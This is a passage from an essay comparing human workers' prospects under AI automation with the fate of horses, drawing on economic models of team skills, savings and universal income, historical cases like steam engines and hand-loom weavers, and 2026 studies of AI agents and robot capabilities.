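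Demand for horses also survived where people wanted the animal itself. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation, and more on farms than in 1960. A taste for human service could similarly protect waiters, nurses and hairdressers. It does little for parcel sorters, because nobody pays extra to have a person sort their parcel.

People might also keep their work because they can combine different skills in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers who score the reverse. It calculates a firm's quality using Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula with equal weights on the two skills, so the weaker skill limits it. A coder or a writer alone has a quality of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its quality is 5. An AI that scored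 3 at both would do better than any of these people working alone but worse than the team.

In their model this protection lasts only while AI systems coordinate badly. Human firms stop growing when the time people spend keeping each other informed outweighs the gain from dividing the work. If copies of an AI could share everything they knew without loss, a larger firm might always do better, and giant AI firms could push out firms run by people. Jobs would then disappear suddenly, instead of gradually as they do when a firm replaces some of its own staff. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, present these as scenarios rather than forecasts. Their example is about office work, but building sites also depend on teams of specialists.

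### Owning the machines, and voting

An owner can stop keeping a horse whose work is worth less than its upkeep. A person whose wage falls below the cost of living needs other income, which could come from owning assets or from public support that people vote for.

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and whose wage falls from $15 an hour to $2 loses $26,000 a year. Replacing that income at a 5% return would take $520,000 in savings, or somewhat less if prices had fallen, and few people earning $15 an hour have anything close to that.

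Workers' savings pay for some of today's machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which automation that cuts wages too quickly loses part of its own funding. At "breakaway", savings from the income of machines are enough to pay for further automation, and machine owners no longer need workers' money. If their model is right, workers would do well to bargain for a share before then, just as dockers and printers got their best terms while employers still needed their agreement.

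Their model also shows why average pay could be a poor warning sign. Near full automation, total pay can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

Governments could share out the income. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. The AI Frontiers commentary predicts that voters will demand something similar, and notes that the Swing riots of 1830 added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832. That Act gave the vote to much of the middle class, but most farm labourers, including men like the rioters, did not get it until 1884. Workers in democracies can already vote, and this difference between people and horses depends less than any other on what machines can do.

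### Cranes and engines in the argument about AI

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from the history of machines. The AI Frontiers commentary uses farming as grounds for hope. Farms employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the eighteenth century and employ less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. The commentary concludes that workers should want AI to be far better than they are at whatever it takes over, which agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning about so-so technologies. This conclusion assumes that people keep some of the necessary tasks.

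The Econlib article begins with young people in Lancashire in the 1800s who could easily find work as apprentice weavers. This is an unfortunate example because hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell by more than two-thirds between 1806 and 1831.

DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, asks whether workers are more like coal or like horses. Better steam engines got more work out of each ton of coal, so people found more uses for it and burned far more. He adds that the steam engine made horse breeders poor, but America had five times as many horses in 1900 as in 1840, and it was the petrol engine that later ruined the breeders.

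Cranes have been better than people at lifting for 2,500 years, but people have done most of the controlling. This precedent is reassuring only if new machines also leave people the work that requires perception, dexterity and judgement, which cranes lacked.

Machines can now do many tasks that depend on perception. Econlib cites a 2024 study in which algorithms read chest X-rays better than radiologists, even for uncommon diseases. Robots find barcodes on moving parcels, and driverless trucks see well enough to carry freight on some routes.

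Machines can now also do much of the work that requires judgement. Imas and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI models were beginning to match or exceed people across many domains, and described developers running thousands of AI agents at once on open mathematical problems. But agents are still bad at working together. In studies that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks in benchmark workflows, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Imas and colleagues think this helps to explain why AI this capable has had no large effect on total employment so far.

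Robots lag people most in dexterity. The humanoid robots of 2026 were still slower than people in car factories and failed at many household tasks, though they nearly matched a person at sorting parcels. The price and slowness of robots are now people's main protection in simple handling work. Doubling Digit's speed would lower the $26 hourly wage ceiling to $13. Halving its cost as well would lower the ceiling to about $6.50, too little to cover rent in any large American city.
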